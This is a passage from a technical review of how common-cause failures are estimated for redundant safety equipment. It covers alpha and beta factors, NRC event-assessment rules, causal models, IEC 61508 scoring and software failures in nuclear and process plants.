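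The rows for 1995–2005 and 1997–2015 make a better comparison because both estimates followed the seven-step procedure from the 2010 white paper. α2 rose by 17% from the first period to the second, although the second includes ten later years in which common-cause events were much rarer. The rise could be an artefact, because the analysts may have fitted different curves to the complete events. Even so, these two rows don't suggest that joint failures of pairs declined faster than single failures.

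For groups of four, changes in method probably matter more than changes in the events. The last column of the table points this way. The ratio of α4 to α2 dropped from 0.40 to 0.12 in a single step, in the 2003 update that lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.5, and it has mostly stayed there. Recalculating α4 from the 1997–2015 events under the older assumptions gives a rough split of the total fall:

| Change | α4 before | α4 after | Factor |
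|---|---|---|---|
| Events of 1997–2015 replace those of 1980–1995 | 0.0186 | 0.0082 | 2.3 |
| ρ falls from 0.85 to 0.5 | 0.0082 | 0.0048 | 1.7 |
| A fitted curve replaces mapping for complete events | 0.0048 | 0.0025 | 1.9 |

Together, the two changes in method lowered α4 by a factor of about 3.3. The split is approximate because it applies the old ρ only to complete events and because the 1998 guidelines did not document their procedure in detail. The first row may also include changes in coding and reporting.

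The same exercise is simpler for pairs because ρ has no effect when the target group has only two components. Mapping the complete events instead of fitting a curve gives an α2 of 0.028. The change in events therefore accounts for a factor of 1.7, and the curve accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

Reading the falling averages as a record of safety would overstate the improvement. For four pumps with Q = 0.01, the calculated probability of losing all four to one cause fell from 1.9E-4 to 2.5E-5, but the change in events supports a fall only to about 8E-5.

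### Differences between types of equipment

Changing the type of equipment moves α2 far more than changing the years of data. Zhang and colleagues give these means for 1997–2015:

| Equipment | Common-cause events | α2, groups of two | Compared with generic α2 | α4, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 15 | 0.0079 | 61% lower | 0.0008 |
| Other | 33 | 0.0093 | 55% lower | 0.0016 |
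| Pumps | 47 | 0.0112 | 45% lower | 0.0009 |
| Valves | 123 | 0.0354 | 73% higher | 0.0030 |
| Strainers | 51 | 0.0969 | 373% higher | 0.0099 |

The highest α2 is twelve times the lowest, and none of the five is within 40% of the generic mean of 0.0205. In the tables of Zhang and colleagues' report, the strainer means are between 3.5 and 4.7 times the generic means for groups of two to four. The report's summary understates this difference as "about 2–3 times higher", and Ma and colleagues repeated the phrase in 2026.

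Strainers probably have the worst values because they usually fail by clogging with debris from outside. All the strainers at an intake filter the same water, so a surge of grass or wind-blown debris reaches them together. Clogging may also spread, because once one screen is blocked, the pumps draw more water through the others, which carries more debris onto them.

Pumps fail mostly through their own bearings, seals and motors, which wear at their own pace. These failures increase the denominator of the alpha factor but not the numerator. Strainers have fewer parts that can break by themselves, although travelling screens have drives. Ma and colleagues' list of example events includes a plant where two of six screens stopped rotating in 2004, which the analysts attributed to the component instead of the environment.

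Generators are at the other end of the table, perhaps because they have many ways to fail individually. A diesel generator needs fuel, cooling, starting air or batteries, and a control system, and a fault in any of them can stop one machine while its neighbour runs normally.

The joint probability depends on Q as well as α2, so a low α2 does not make generators a small risk. The NRC's figures for a generator failing to run imply a Q of about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues estimate an α2 of 0.0108 for this failure, which gives a probability of about 3.2E-4 that one cause stops both generators of a pair. Two travelling screens, with an α2 of 0.271, would have the same joint probability if each had a Q of only 0.0012.

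Values also vary widely within a type, which the averages do not show. Air-operated valves in auxiliary feedwater systems had about 1.5 double failures among 35 failures in groups of two, which gives an α2 of 0.042. That is thirty times the 0.0014 from the record for motor-operated valves, although both values are based on very few joint failures. The gap is wider than the one between strainers and generators. Main steam stop valves accounted for 39 of the 123 valve events, so they strongly influence the prior for both kinds of valve.

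### How widely to pool

A narrow pool contains fewer but more relevant events than a wide one. Which is better depends on whether the differences between types are larger than the statistical error in a small sample.

For generators, the narrow pool of 15 events gives a better estimate than the wide pool of 268. If events occur at random, a count of 15 typically varies by about four, or 26%, while a count of 268 varies by only 6%. But the generic α2 from the wide pool is 2.6 times the generator mean, an error much larger than the gain in precision. The 26% somewhat understates the uncertainty, since each partial event counts as less than a whole joint failure, but doubling it would not change the conclusion.

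Smaller pools favor the generic prior. Safety valves had four common-cause events and batteries had one. Zhang and colleagues warn against dividing components too finely and group the less common types as "other", a pool that includes circuit breakers, battery chargers and compressors. An estimate for batteries that uses the "other" prior therefore rests mainly on breakers and chargers, which supplied 21 of the 33 events. That prior does not obviously describe batteries better than the generic one does.

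Even for a single type of machine, pooled data can cover different designs. The NRC pools failure data for emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers, including Fairbanks Morse, Worthington and General Motors. If the two generators at a plant have significantly different designs, a design flaw in one may not affect the other, and the pooled parameter could overstate how likely they are to fail together. The NRC accepts using the pooled parameter because the generators will probably still share a maintenance crew and an environment, and it suggests testing how much the assumption matters.

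Analysts face the same choice when deciding which years of data to use. In 1998, failures of the packing that seals the pump shaft affected both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps at one plant. The pumps have different drives so that a single fault is less likely to stop both. This event is in the generic prior for 1997–2015, but the 2006–2020 data contain no such failure across different types of feedwater pump. An analyst who used only the recent data would have no event showing that this kind of failure can happen.

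Staff at the NRC and INL now prefer priors for each type of equipment. Zhang and colleagues argue that these better represent how vulnerable each type is, and their results for travelling screens show how much the generic prior can shift an estimate based on few failures. The α2 for plugged screens in groups of two is 0.146 with the generic prior and 0.271 with the strainer prior. These two results imply a record of about 18 failures, five or six of them double, which alone would give an α2 of roughly 0.31. The generic prior has a weight of 23, more than the recorded failures, so it pulled the estimate down towards the average for all equipment types.

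For diesel generators failing to start, by contrast, the change of prior lowers α2 in groups of two from 0.0083 to 0.0069, and α4 in groups of four by a third. Plants' calculated risk from generators should therefore fall slightly, while their risk from blocked intakes rises.

Ma and colleagues reported in 2026 that the new priors will replace the generic ones in the update for 2011–2025, and that the results will go into the NRC's plant risk models. The case for separate priors is strong for strainers and generators, whose means differ most from the generic one. The priors will become harder to keep up to date. If the roughly 89 common-cause events expected for 2011–2025 are divided among component types as the earlier ones were, only about five will involve generators. A generator prior built from those five events would be much weaker than the present one, and INL may have to choose between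 pooling component types again and keeping old events.

### The 10% default

Engineers often assume a beta factor of about 10% when they have no data. They were already using it as a rule of thumb in the 1980s, and the screening value of 0.10 for a pair under simultaneous testing gave it official backing. The data of the time supported it fairly well. The 1980–1995 average α2 of 0.047 converts to a beta factor of 9% under simultaneous testing, or 4.7% under staggered testing.

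The more recent averages are mostly lower. Converting the 1997–2015 means for pairs gives the following beta factors:

| Equipment | Staggered testing | Simultaneous testing |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Other | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Pumps | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| All equipment | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Valves | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Strainers | 9.7% | 17.7% |

As a best estimate, 10% is too high for everything except strainers. For pumps, it is too high by a factor of four to nine, depending on how the plant tests them.

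A default that errs on the high side can still be more accurate than assuming independence, depending on how reliable the components are. Take a pair with a true beta factor of 2.05%. If Q is 0.001, the probability that both fail is about 2.1E-5. Assuming independence gives 1E-6, which is too low by a factor of 21, while the 10% default gives 1E-4, which is too high by a factor of less than five. If Q is 0.01, as in the earlier two-pump example, independence is too low by a factor of three and the default is too high by a factor of 3.6. For fairly unreliable components, the default is therefore no more accurate than ignoring shared causes, though an error on the high side is usually safer.

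Like any single beta factor, the default is much less accurate for larger groups. With Q = 0.01, applying the 10% default to four pumps under staggered testing gives a joint failure probability of 1E-3, forty times the result from the average α4.

For a pair of unfamiliar components, a beta factor of 10% remains a reasonable screening value as long as no strong outside hazard affects both. Travelling screens don't meet that condition. Their α2 of 0.271 corresponds to a beta factor of 27% under staggered testing and 43% under simultaneous testing, so the default would understate their joint failure probability by a factor of about three or four relative to the data.

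## Revising the joint probability after one failure is observed

The estimates so far apply to a plant where nothing has failed yet, but inspectors often have to assess a plant after a failure. Suppose one of a plant's two pumps fails a test because of poor maintenance, while the other still works. To judge how serious the lapse was, the inspector needs to know how likely the second pump was to fail too.

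For two pumps that the plant tests in turn, Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, give the probability that both fail as

α1²Q² + α2Q.

The first term covers two separate failures and the second covers a shared cause. The probability that both fail, given that one already has, is this sum divided by Q:

α1²Q + α2.

With the earlier values of Q = 0.01 and α2 = 0.0205, the first formula gives 0.0003 and the second gives 0.030, a hundred times higher.

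Most of that increase comes from the fact that one pump has already failed. If the pumps were independent, the probability of losing both would still rise a hundredfold, from 1E-4 to 0.01. Shared causes account for the difference between 0.01 and 0.03.

If the analyst decides that whatever broke the first pump could not have affected the second, the α2 term drops out and the result is α1Q, or 0.0098. Calling the failure independent therefore divides the result by three, or by 22 for more reliable pumps with Q = 0.001.

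Whether the failure is judged independent matters even more in larger groups. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) works through an example with invented data for a group of three components. The probability of losing all three is 1.91E-5 before any failure and 9.52E-3 after one failure with a potentially shared cause. If the failure was independent, the paper's formula gives a common-cause term of 1.43E-5. That is too low, because it leaves out causes that would have failed all three components and could still fail the remaining two. Adding those causes, and the chance that the other two fail separately, gives about 3.7E-5. With that correction, the judgment about independence still changes the probability of losing all three by a factor of more than 250.

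### The NRC's ground rules

The NRC does this calculation in its Significance Determination Process, which grades the lapses that inspectors find by how much risk they added. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) contains the rules. The analyst treats the observed failure as certain but assigns the usual probability of failure to equipment that worked. If the analyst treated those successes as certain too, every event that stopped short of an accident would have a calculated risk of zero.

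Inspectors describe the cause as a lapse by the plant's organisation, without naming the part that broke. For example, they should write "inadequate test control" without adding that the tests followed the installation of bearings. The NRC calls this lapse the proximate cause, whereas in the event database the proximate cause is often physical, such as a seized bearing.

A broad description of a failure's cause makes it hard to argue that the failure was independent. At one plant, a diesel generator failed to start because paint had bound parts of its fuel linkage. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, so the plant could argue that the fault was confined to one machine. But the NRC defined the lapse as failing to check that equipment works after maintenance, which could have left a different fault undetected on the other generator. In another case, a plastic shipping plug left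 on a generator's oil strainer caused a leak 25 minutes into a test run. The plant's four other generators had proper metal caps, but the NRC blamed poor control of purchasing, which applied to all five.

Successful tests of the remaining equipment do not lower the estimate either. The NRC points out that a shared failure is unlikely even after the first failure, so these tests would normally succeed anyway. In the two-pump example, the second pump would pass about 97 times in 100. A pass shows that the pump was working that day, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the same lapse could have damaged it under a different maintenance schedule, which is the risk the NRC wants to assess.

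The rules allow three kinds of exception, all of which the NRC expects to be rare:

- The components differ in some detail that the risk model ignores, and the difference prevents them from sharing the cause.
- The model should represent the dependence directly. If one power supply serves several relief valves, for instance, the analyst should add it to the fault tree.
- The plant has an unusual defence that the industry's failure data do not reflect. Staggered testing and separate maintenance crews don't qualify, because many plants have used them for years.

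The way analysts calculate α2 supports this strictness. An α2 of 0.0205 means 20.5 double failures per 1,000 failure events, and those events also include many single failures whose causes could never have spread. If analysts could identify 500 of those single failures as independent, all the double failures would be among the other 500 events, and the right α2 for those would be 0.041. Treating some failures as independent while still applying 0.0205 to the rest would understate the overall risk.

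The rules are lenient in one respect, because they consider only components in the same group, although poor maintenance can affect other systems too. The NRC acknowledges that this may understate the risk, but says that the available models and data do not cover effects across systems.

### The objection to averaging over causes

Plant operators object that α2 is an average over all causes. They argue that if extreme weather disabled a pump, the calculation shouldn't include joint failures from design errors or careless maintenance.

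The NRC accepts that the average may be too high or too low for a particular event. It defends the average by arguing that the main alternative, leaving the common-cause probability unchanged after the failure, always understates the risk. This is a good reason to revise the probability, but it doesn't justify using the same α2 for every cause.

### Causal alpha factors

The causal alpha factor model calculates a separate alpha factor for each cause. It comes from a proposal by O’Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. If n_k,i is the number of events in which cause i failed exactly k components, and n_i is the number of all failure events from that cause, then

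α_k,i = n_k,i / n_i.

Each cause also has a weight, γ_i = n_i / n, which is its share of all n failure events. Multiplying each causal alpha factor by its weight and adding the results gives the ordinary alpha factor:

Σ γ_i × α_k,i = Σ n_k,i / n = α_k.

The plant's ordinary risk model can therefore stay as it is. When the analyst knows what caused a failure, they set that cause's weight to 1 and the others to 0.

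The American version uses the database's five cause groups (component, design, environment, human and other) because there are too few events to split among its 16 individual causes. Ma and colleagues illustrated the method in 2021 with 184 failures of diesel generators to start, treating them all as if they had occurred in pairs of generators.

| Cause group | All failure events | Common-cause events | α2 for this cause | Weight |
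|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 100 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.543 |
| Design | 24 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.130 |
| Environment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Human | 40 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.217 |
| Other | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| All causes | 184 | 4 | 0.022 | 1 |

The weighted sum is 0.022, the same as 4 / 184. The data in the table are so thin that a single environmental common-cause event would have raised that group's α2 from zero to 0.125. In practice, analysts therefore combine the counts with a prior for each cause.

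In 2026, Ma and colleagues reported an overall α2 of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps failing to start, and higher values for three of the five cause groups. The last column below gives the result of the conditional formula for a pair of pumps with Q = 0.01.

| Cause of the first failure | α2 | Probability that the second pump fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 0.0107 | 0.020 |
| Design | 0.0152 | 0.025 |
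| Human | 0.0194 | 0.029 |
| Environment | 0.0347 | 0.044 |

The overall figure is a weighted average of the five values, not their sum, because splitting the events by cause divides the single failures as well as the joint ones. Three of the values can therefore each exceed it, while the "component" and "other" groups bring the average down. If the weights for pumps matched those that Ma and colleagues gave in 2021 for start failures of all equipment, these two groups would need an average α2 of about 0.006.

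These figures weaken the operators' case, at least for pumps. The NRC grades only lapses by the plant, which will mostly have human or design causes, and the causal value for both is higher than the average. For other equipment, the causal value can be higher or lower. Across the types of equipment and failure in the American tables, the value for human causes ranges from about 90% below the ordinary α2 to 100% above it.

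### Problems with assigning causes

The database allows only one cause per event, so a coder who reads that an old part wore out has to blame either the part or the maintenance programme that should have replaced it. Wishart and colleagues suggest splitting such an event, assigning half to the component and half to maintenance. They also propose four new cause groups: design, component, maintenance and operations. Either change would require analysts to recode every failure in the database, including the thousands of single failures.

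The existing codes are also inconsistent. Wishart and colleagues found a common-cause event coded as a construction or installation error, which belongs to the design group. The records of its two individual failures listed an inadequate procedure, which belongs to the human group. If the analyst takes joint failures from the common-cause records and total failures from the individual-failure records, this event raises α2 for design causes without adding to the number of design failures.

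Failures with no known cause create a bias that is easier to measure. Wishart and colleagues count 437.6 independent failures but only two common-cause events with an unknown cause, probably because analysts investigate joint failures more thoroughly. The known-cause groups are therefore missing many single failures that belong in them, which makes their alpha factors too high. Ma and colleagues (2021) tabulated start failures for all equipment, and 488 of 1,340 had no known cause, while all 28 common-cause events had one. Spreading the 488 across the known causes in proportion would lower each causal α2 by 36%. A correction of that size would reduce the pump value for design from 0.0152 to 0.0097, below the overall figure, and the human value from 0.0194 to 0.0123.

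Even with perfect coding, the cause groups would often fit the NRC's findings poorly. Inadequate purchasing control in the shipping-plug case could count as either a design or a human cause, as could the 1997 pump overhaul, and the choice would change the calculated risk.

Dividing events by cause also forces analysts to pool dissimilar equipment. The prior for environmental causes combines pumps with strainers, so the pumps' environmental α2 of 0.0347 may partly reflect how strainers fail.

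The resulting estimates are often too uncertain to use. About a quarter of the entries in the causal dataset have an error factor (usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would remove every entry above 20 and use another method, such as expert judgement, where a model needs a value.

In *Research Activities Associated with the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023), Hunter, Ng and colleagues wrote that the NRC and INL were still developing the model for possible use in these assessments. By 2026, Ma and colleagues instead recommended alpha factors based on equipment-specific priors. They wrote that the NRC was still evaluating causal alpha factors but that no further research was planned.

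### Bayesian networks

The main alternative is to model the causes themselves with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The probability of each event depends on the events whose arrows point to it. When the analyst enters an observation, such as a failed pump, software updates the probabilities of the other events.

Kelly and colleagues sketched such a network for two diesel generators and nine possible causes. Because each cause can be present or absent, a full description would require 2⁹ = 512 conditional probabilities for each generator. They instead assumed that the causes act separately, so each requires only one number. With illustrative inputs, the second generator's failure probability starts at 0.0051. After the first generator fails, it rises to 0.0068 if an accidental human action is present and to 0.0095 if a design error is. In their example,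 the ordinary alpha-factor method gives only two values, 0.0049 for an independent failure and 0.03 for a potentially shared one.

O'Connor and Mosleh developed a fuller version, the General Dependency Model, in *A General Cause Based Methodology*. It uses three probabilities for each cause: that a harmful condition arises, that the condition makes a component fail (p), and that the condition spreads from one component to another (η). For two identical components, the causal α2 equals p × η.

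Unlike alpha factors, this model can link different kinds of equipment. O'Connor and Mosleh's example is a cooling system with two generators and three pumps. The first pump shares a maintenance team and a room with the second pump and both generators, but it shares only an installation procedure with the third. When the first pump fails for an unknown reason, the probability that the whole system fails rises from 2.2E-4 to 0.038. That probability is 0.053 if the cause was a maintenance error, but only 0.014 if it was the installation procedure, which just one other pump shares. An analyst who is unsure of the cause can enter odds for each one. Odds of 70 to 30 in favour of installation over maintenance give an estimate of about 0.02.

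Failure records determine p × η much better than p or η separately. The pumps' human α2 of 0.0194 is equally consistent with a condition that always spreads but rarely causes a failure (η = 1, p = 0.0194) and one that spreads one time in ten and causes a failure about one time in five (η = 0.1, p = 0.194). The two cases give different predictions for a more delicate component that fails whenever the condition reaches it. Once the condition has reached one of the pumps, this component would certainly fail in the first case but would have only a 10% chance of failing in the second. Analysts have to choose between such cases using engineering judgement or other data.

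In their 2021 study, Ma and colleagues judged the General Dependency Model impractical for the NRC's plant models because a network covering a whole plant would be unwieldy, some of its inputs could not be observed, and new software to solve it would be prohibitively expensive. They chose the causal alpha factor approach partly because it left the existing fault trees unchanged. A network would still need reliable information about causes, so the coding problems that have held back causal alpha factors would affect it too.

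## Estimating dependence where no joint failure has been recorded

The methods described so far all need recorded failures, and they work poorly without at least a few joint ones. A newly designed controller has no record, and a component used in only a few reactors may have a record of single failures but no joint ones. Analysts still have to represent joint failure in the fault tree. For hardware, they usually score the plant's defences against shared causes or borrow a prior from other equipment. For software, they often check whether the plant could survive the joint failure instead of estimating its probability.

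### Scoring a system's defences

Humphreys published one of the first scoring methods in 1987. An analyst rates eight factors in a system's design, operation and environment, then uses weights based on expert judgement to convert the ratings into a beta factor between 0.01% and 30% (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*).

The Unified Partial Method (UPM) refined this approach and became standard in Britain's nuclear industry. Its eight categories are redundancy and diversity, separation, understanding, analysis, operator interaction, safety culture, environmental control and environmental testing. The analyst scores the system in each category, and the scores determine one beta factor for the whole system.

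UPM needs no failure data, and the analyst has to understand the system but need not be an expert on it. Scoring also makes the analyst check details of the actual plant, such as whether its pumps are in one room or two. But *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) lists several weaknesses. The weights came from an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, so they have little connection to operating experience. UPM also ignores changes over time and treats a pump on standby like one that runs continuously.

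The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted the same approach for IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in many industries. A late draft of part 6 set out the scoring table (IEC, 1997). The second edition also has a method for hardware failures (IEC, 2010), and the draft of the next edition still uses beta factors (IEC, 2025).

The table covers systems of redundant channels, each of which can trigger the safety function by itself. The analyst answers yes or no to about 40 questions and adds up the points for every yes. The draft's example has two designs, one with identical channels and one with channels built from different technologies. Both get half the available points outside the diversity category.

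| Category | Example of a question | Identical channels | Diverse channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Are the channels in separate cabinets? | 5 | 5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | Do the channels use different electrical technologies? | 3 | 17.5 |
| Complexity and experience | Has the same hardware run for over five years in similar conditions? | 5 | 5 |
| Analysis and feedback | Did design reviews consider common-cause failure? | 5 | 5 |
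| Procedures | Do crews stagger maintenance of the channels? | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Competence and training | Have the designers had training in common-cause failure? | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental control | Does the plant limit access to the equipment? | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental testing | Has the system passed tests for heat, vibration and interference? | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 44.5 | 59 |

A second table converts the total into a beta factor:

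| Total points | Beta factor for logic | Beta factor for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |
| From 45 up to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| From 70 up to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| At least 120 | 0.5% | 1% |

For a logic system, the diverse design gets a beta factor of 2% and the identical one gets 5%. The draft's example gives 2% for both, which must be a slip, because two lines later it converts the same score of 44.5 to 5%.

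The slip shows how much the thresholds matter. Half a point more would have divided the identical design's beta factor by 2.5, but the next 24 points after that would not have changed it. Hauge and colleagues criticise this insensitivity because an engineer who improves the separation between channels will often see no change in the result.

Some of the relative scores are also hard to justify. Documented training of designers and maintainers in common-cause failure scores ten points. Building one channel from relays and the other from electronics scores only seven, although it would protect against many causes of failure that training would not. Environmental testing scores 20, the most of any question.

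### Credit for automatic checks

IEC modified the older scoring methods to give credit for diagnostic tests, in which electronic channels check themselves and each other. Suppose a cooling fan shared by two channels fails. The channels warm at different rates, so the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. If a test detects the first failure within a minute and shuts the plant down, the second failure no longer matters.

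The question table therefore has two columns of points. X points are for defences that diagnostic tests make more effective, such as diversity, and Y points are for the rest. The ordinary score is X + Y. For failures that the tests can detect, the score is

X × (Z + 1) + Y,

where Z runs from 0 to 2 and depends on how often the tests run and what share of failures they detect. The identical design has X = 21 and Y = 23.5. If tests run at least once a minute and detect 99% of failures, Z is 2, the score rises to 21 × 3 + 23.5 = 86.5, and the beta factor for detectable failures is 1%. The other 1% of failures keep the original 5%. The combined beta factor is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 1.04%.

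Good diagnostics thus cut the identical design's beta factor nearly fivefold, twice as much as diversity does. This reduction applies only if the plant responds quickly enough after a fault, usually by shutting down automatically. IEC notes that automatic shutdown is unlikely to be feasible in the process industries, and a plant that keeps running with the fault gets no reduction.

Multiplying a beta factor by the rate of random hardware failure also assumes that common-cause failures rise and fall with random ones. IEC calls the justification for a direct relationship "tenuous" but believes that a correlation exists in practice. Unreliable equipment needs more repairs, and each repair is another chance for a maintenance error that could affect several channels. This partly answers the earlier worry about the plant that buys better bearings, because crews have fewer chances to use the wrong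 lubricant when pumps break less often.

### Comparing the scores with recorded failures

IEC had no data on common-cause hardware failures for calibrating the method, and states that its tables are based on engineering judgement. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) found that the 2010 edition does not explain the points for its 37 questions, so nobody can tell how many points a new question should get.

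They add 33 questions and replace the scoring with a simpler scheme. The analyst first judges the industry's safety culture, which sets the maximum beta factor at 10% if the culture is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor. The answers then determine what fraction of that maximum applies. But the three maximums are also based on judgement, and changing the culture rating from "strong" to "poor" triples the result even if every answer stays the same.

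Agreement between UPM and the IEC table would be weak evidence for either, because IEC based its method on Humphreys' system and on UPM. If Humphreys misjudged the importance of separation, all three methods could contain the same error.

Hauge and colleagues provide a better check. They worked with staff from six Norwegian oil and gas installations to review about 12,000 maintenance notifications covering three to four years. They looked for dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real demand, then counted how many had occurred in joint events.

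| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | In joint events | Suggested beta factor | Earlier handbook value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

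All seven suggested values are above 10%, the highest beta factor the IEC table allows for sensors or actuators. The equipment in the Norwegian review was largely the kind for which IEC wrote the table. Apart from the pressure safety valves, most of it had a safety integrity level, the standard's grade for how reliable a safety function must be. This weakens the possible objection that IEC's values are low because they assume the plant follows the rest of the standard, which is meant to prevent design and maintenance errors.

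A more serious objection is that the reviewers counted simultaneous failures of similar components as a joint event even if the components belonged to different safety functions. For example, two blowdown valves on separate sections of pipe could count, although neither was a spare for the other. The suggested values partly allow for this, since they are only about half the raw share of failures that occurred in joint events. For shutdown valves, that raw share was 24% (68 of 279).

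The estimate for the level transmitters depends heavily on the method. They had 54 hidden failures, of which 13 occurred in three joint events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24%. Counting each joint event as two failures gives 13%. A third formula uses the number of transmitters exposed to the shared cause, which wasn't recorded. Hauge and colleagues assumed nine, the number disabled in the largest event, and got 18%. The smallest installation had about 30 level transmitters, and if each exposed group were that large, the same formula would give 5%.

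The review therefore makes a good case that 5% was too low for these installations, but it doesn't establish 15% as the right value for a redundant pair. It also tests only the range of the IEC table, which could be right even if high-scoring systems had no fewer joint failures than low-scoring ones.

In nuclear plants, the limited evidence suggests that scoring errs in the other direction. Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite a 2010 benchmark by Dewailly, Bonnevialle and Nguyen for groups of four components, in which UPM gave much higher joint failure probabilities than the Multiple Greek Letter model did with plant data. They also cite a 1994 analysis of diesel generators and similar systems by Bickley, Brand and Peirce, which suggested that three of UPM's weights might need adjusting.

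Checklists are probably more useful for adjusting a measured value than for producing one from nothing. Hauge and colleagues use them to raise or lower the average beta factor for a type of equipment according to an installation's defences. Rowlands and El-Shanawany suggest that UPM's categories could be used to adjust alpha factors in the same way. Judgement would then affect only the estimate of how far a plant differs from the average.

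### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors use carbon dioxide instead of water to carry heat from the core. Some of their equipment, such as the circulators that drive the gas, has no counterpart in a water-cooled plant, so the American and international databases have no alpha factors for it. The fleet was also small, with 14 reactors at the time of Rowlands and El-Shanawany's paper.

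EDF Energy, which runs these reactors, had used UPM and commissioned a study of whether it could switch to alpha factors. The analysts scored the fleet's own failure reports with rules based on the American and international ones. They scored timing generously, giving two components in continuous operation the full timing factor of 1 if they failed within a month of each other. The international guidelines give 0.5 unless both failures fall within the mission time. Even so, the preliminary results were zero for α3 and every higher alpha factor.

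One way to avoid putting these zeros in the risk model is to use the NRC's generic values. These values assume staggered testing, but the software for the British models assumed simultaneous testing, so entering α4 without conversion would overstate the probability of losing all four components nearly fourfold. Dividing each alpha factor by its subscript (α2 by 2, α3 by 3 and so on) corrects this to within about 1.5%.

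Another option is a Bayesian update with the fleet's own failures. Rowlands and El-Shanawany wanted to avoid working with several alpha factors at once, so they tried giving each factor its own beta prior. They compared this with a Dirichlet prior, using 14 invented failures and setting every prior parameter to 1. They ran a simulation, but the means are simple fractions:

| Components failed | Invented failures | Mean with separate beta priors | Mean with a Dirichlet prior |
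|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12/16 = 0.750 | 12/18 = 0.667 |
| 2 | 2 | 3/16 = 0.188 | 3/18 = 0.167 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/16 = 0.125 | 2/18 = 0.111 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/16 = 0.063 | 1/18 = 0.056 |
| Sum | 14 | 1.125 | 1 |

Alpha factors have to add up to 1, but the separate priors give 1.125. Rowlands and El-Shanawany found this total larger than expected and left it for further investigation. It is too large because each Beta(1, 1) prior has a mean of one half, so the four prior means add up to 2, and 14 failures are too few to remove the excess. Replacing each prior with Beta(1, 3) would give exactly the Dirichlet results and still let the analyst update one factor at a time.

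The choice of imagined events matters far more than this discrepancy. The Dirichlet prior includes one imagined failure of all four components, so it gives an α4 of 0.056 although the data contain no such failure. That is 22 times the American average of 0.0025. An analyst would need 396 failures, none involving all four components, before this prior gave a value as low as the average. Updating the American pump prior with the same 14 failures gives an α4 of about 0.0009, roughly 60 times lower than 0.056. With so few data, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, and there is no obvious source of a prior for a component unique to one fleet.

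German guidance leaves less room for judgement. In *Methods for the treatment of common cause failures in redundant systems*, Berg, Görtz and Kesten report that the guidance requires analysts to derive model parameters transparently from operating experience. They apply a simulation model to highly redundant groups with few observed events. The requirement makes it easier to see where a number came from, but analysts of a small fleet still have little operating experience to draw on.

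### Identical software in every channel

Two pumps of the same design wear at different rates, so one usually fails while the other still works. Software fails when it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly, rather than through wear, and identical programs respond to identical inputs in the same way. A second copy can therefore protect against a fault in the program only if the two copies receive different inputs.

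In practice, channels often receive slightly different inputs because each has its own sensors and reads them at slightly different times. This difference may keep one channel working when another fails. How often it does so depends on the fault, which is unknown because engineers would already have corrected a fault they knew about.

Past failures are also less useful as evidence about software than about pumps. A pump with a new bearing can fail the same way again, but once programmers correct a software fault in every copy, the failure that revealed it is evidence about a version no longer in use. Failure-free operation is useful evidence only if the program has already received the kinds of inputs an accident would produce, and a protection system may never face a real accident.

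IEC leaves software out of its beta factor for related reasons. The factor multiplies a rate of random hardware failure, which doesn't depend on the program's complexity. IEC also considers it impracticable to model software failures. Another part of the standard instead prescribes software development practices, which are stricter for higher safety integrity levels. IEC warns users not to treat the hardware result as the failure rate of the whole system.

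Some researchers have nevertheless extended scoring to software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor and stresses the need to identify software-specific attributes. Govardhan Rao and colleagues include a question about whether the channels run separately developed programs. These are reasonable things to examine, but software has even fewer recorded failures than hardware for calibrating the scores.

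Ma and colleagues (2026) divide digital common-cause failures into two kinds. An internal failure disables redundant parts of the digital system, such as two copies of a program. An external failure occurs when the digital system fails and disables other equipment, possibly in several plant systems. One fault can cause both. For example, if a fault disables every channel that starts the cooling pumps, the pumps will not run even though nothing is wrong with them.

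The fault tree can explicitly show external failures, such as the failure of a shared switchboard, but it still needs a probability that the digital system fails. If that system has redundant channels, most of this probability may come from internal failures. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked INL to explore whether operating experience could be used to estimate such probabilities. The study was unfinished when Ma and colleagues presented their paper in July 2026.

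### Assuming the joint failure

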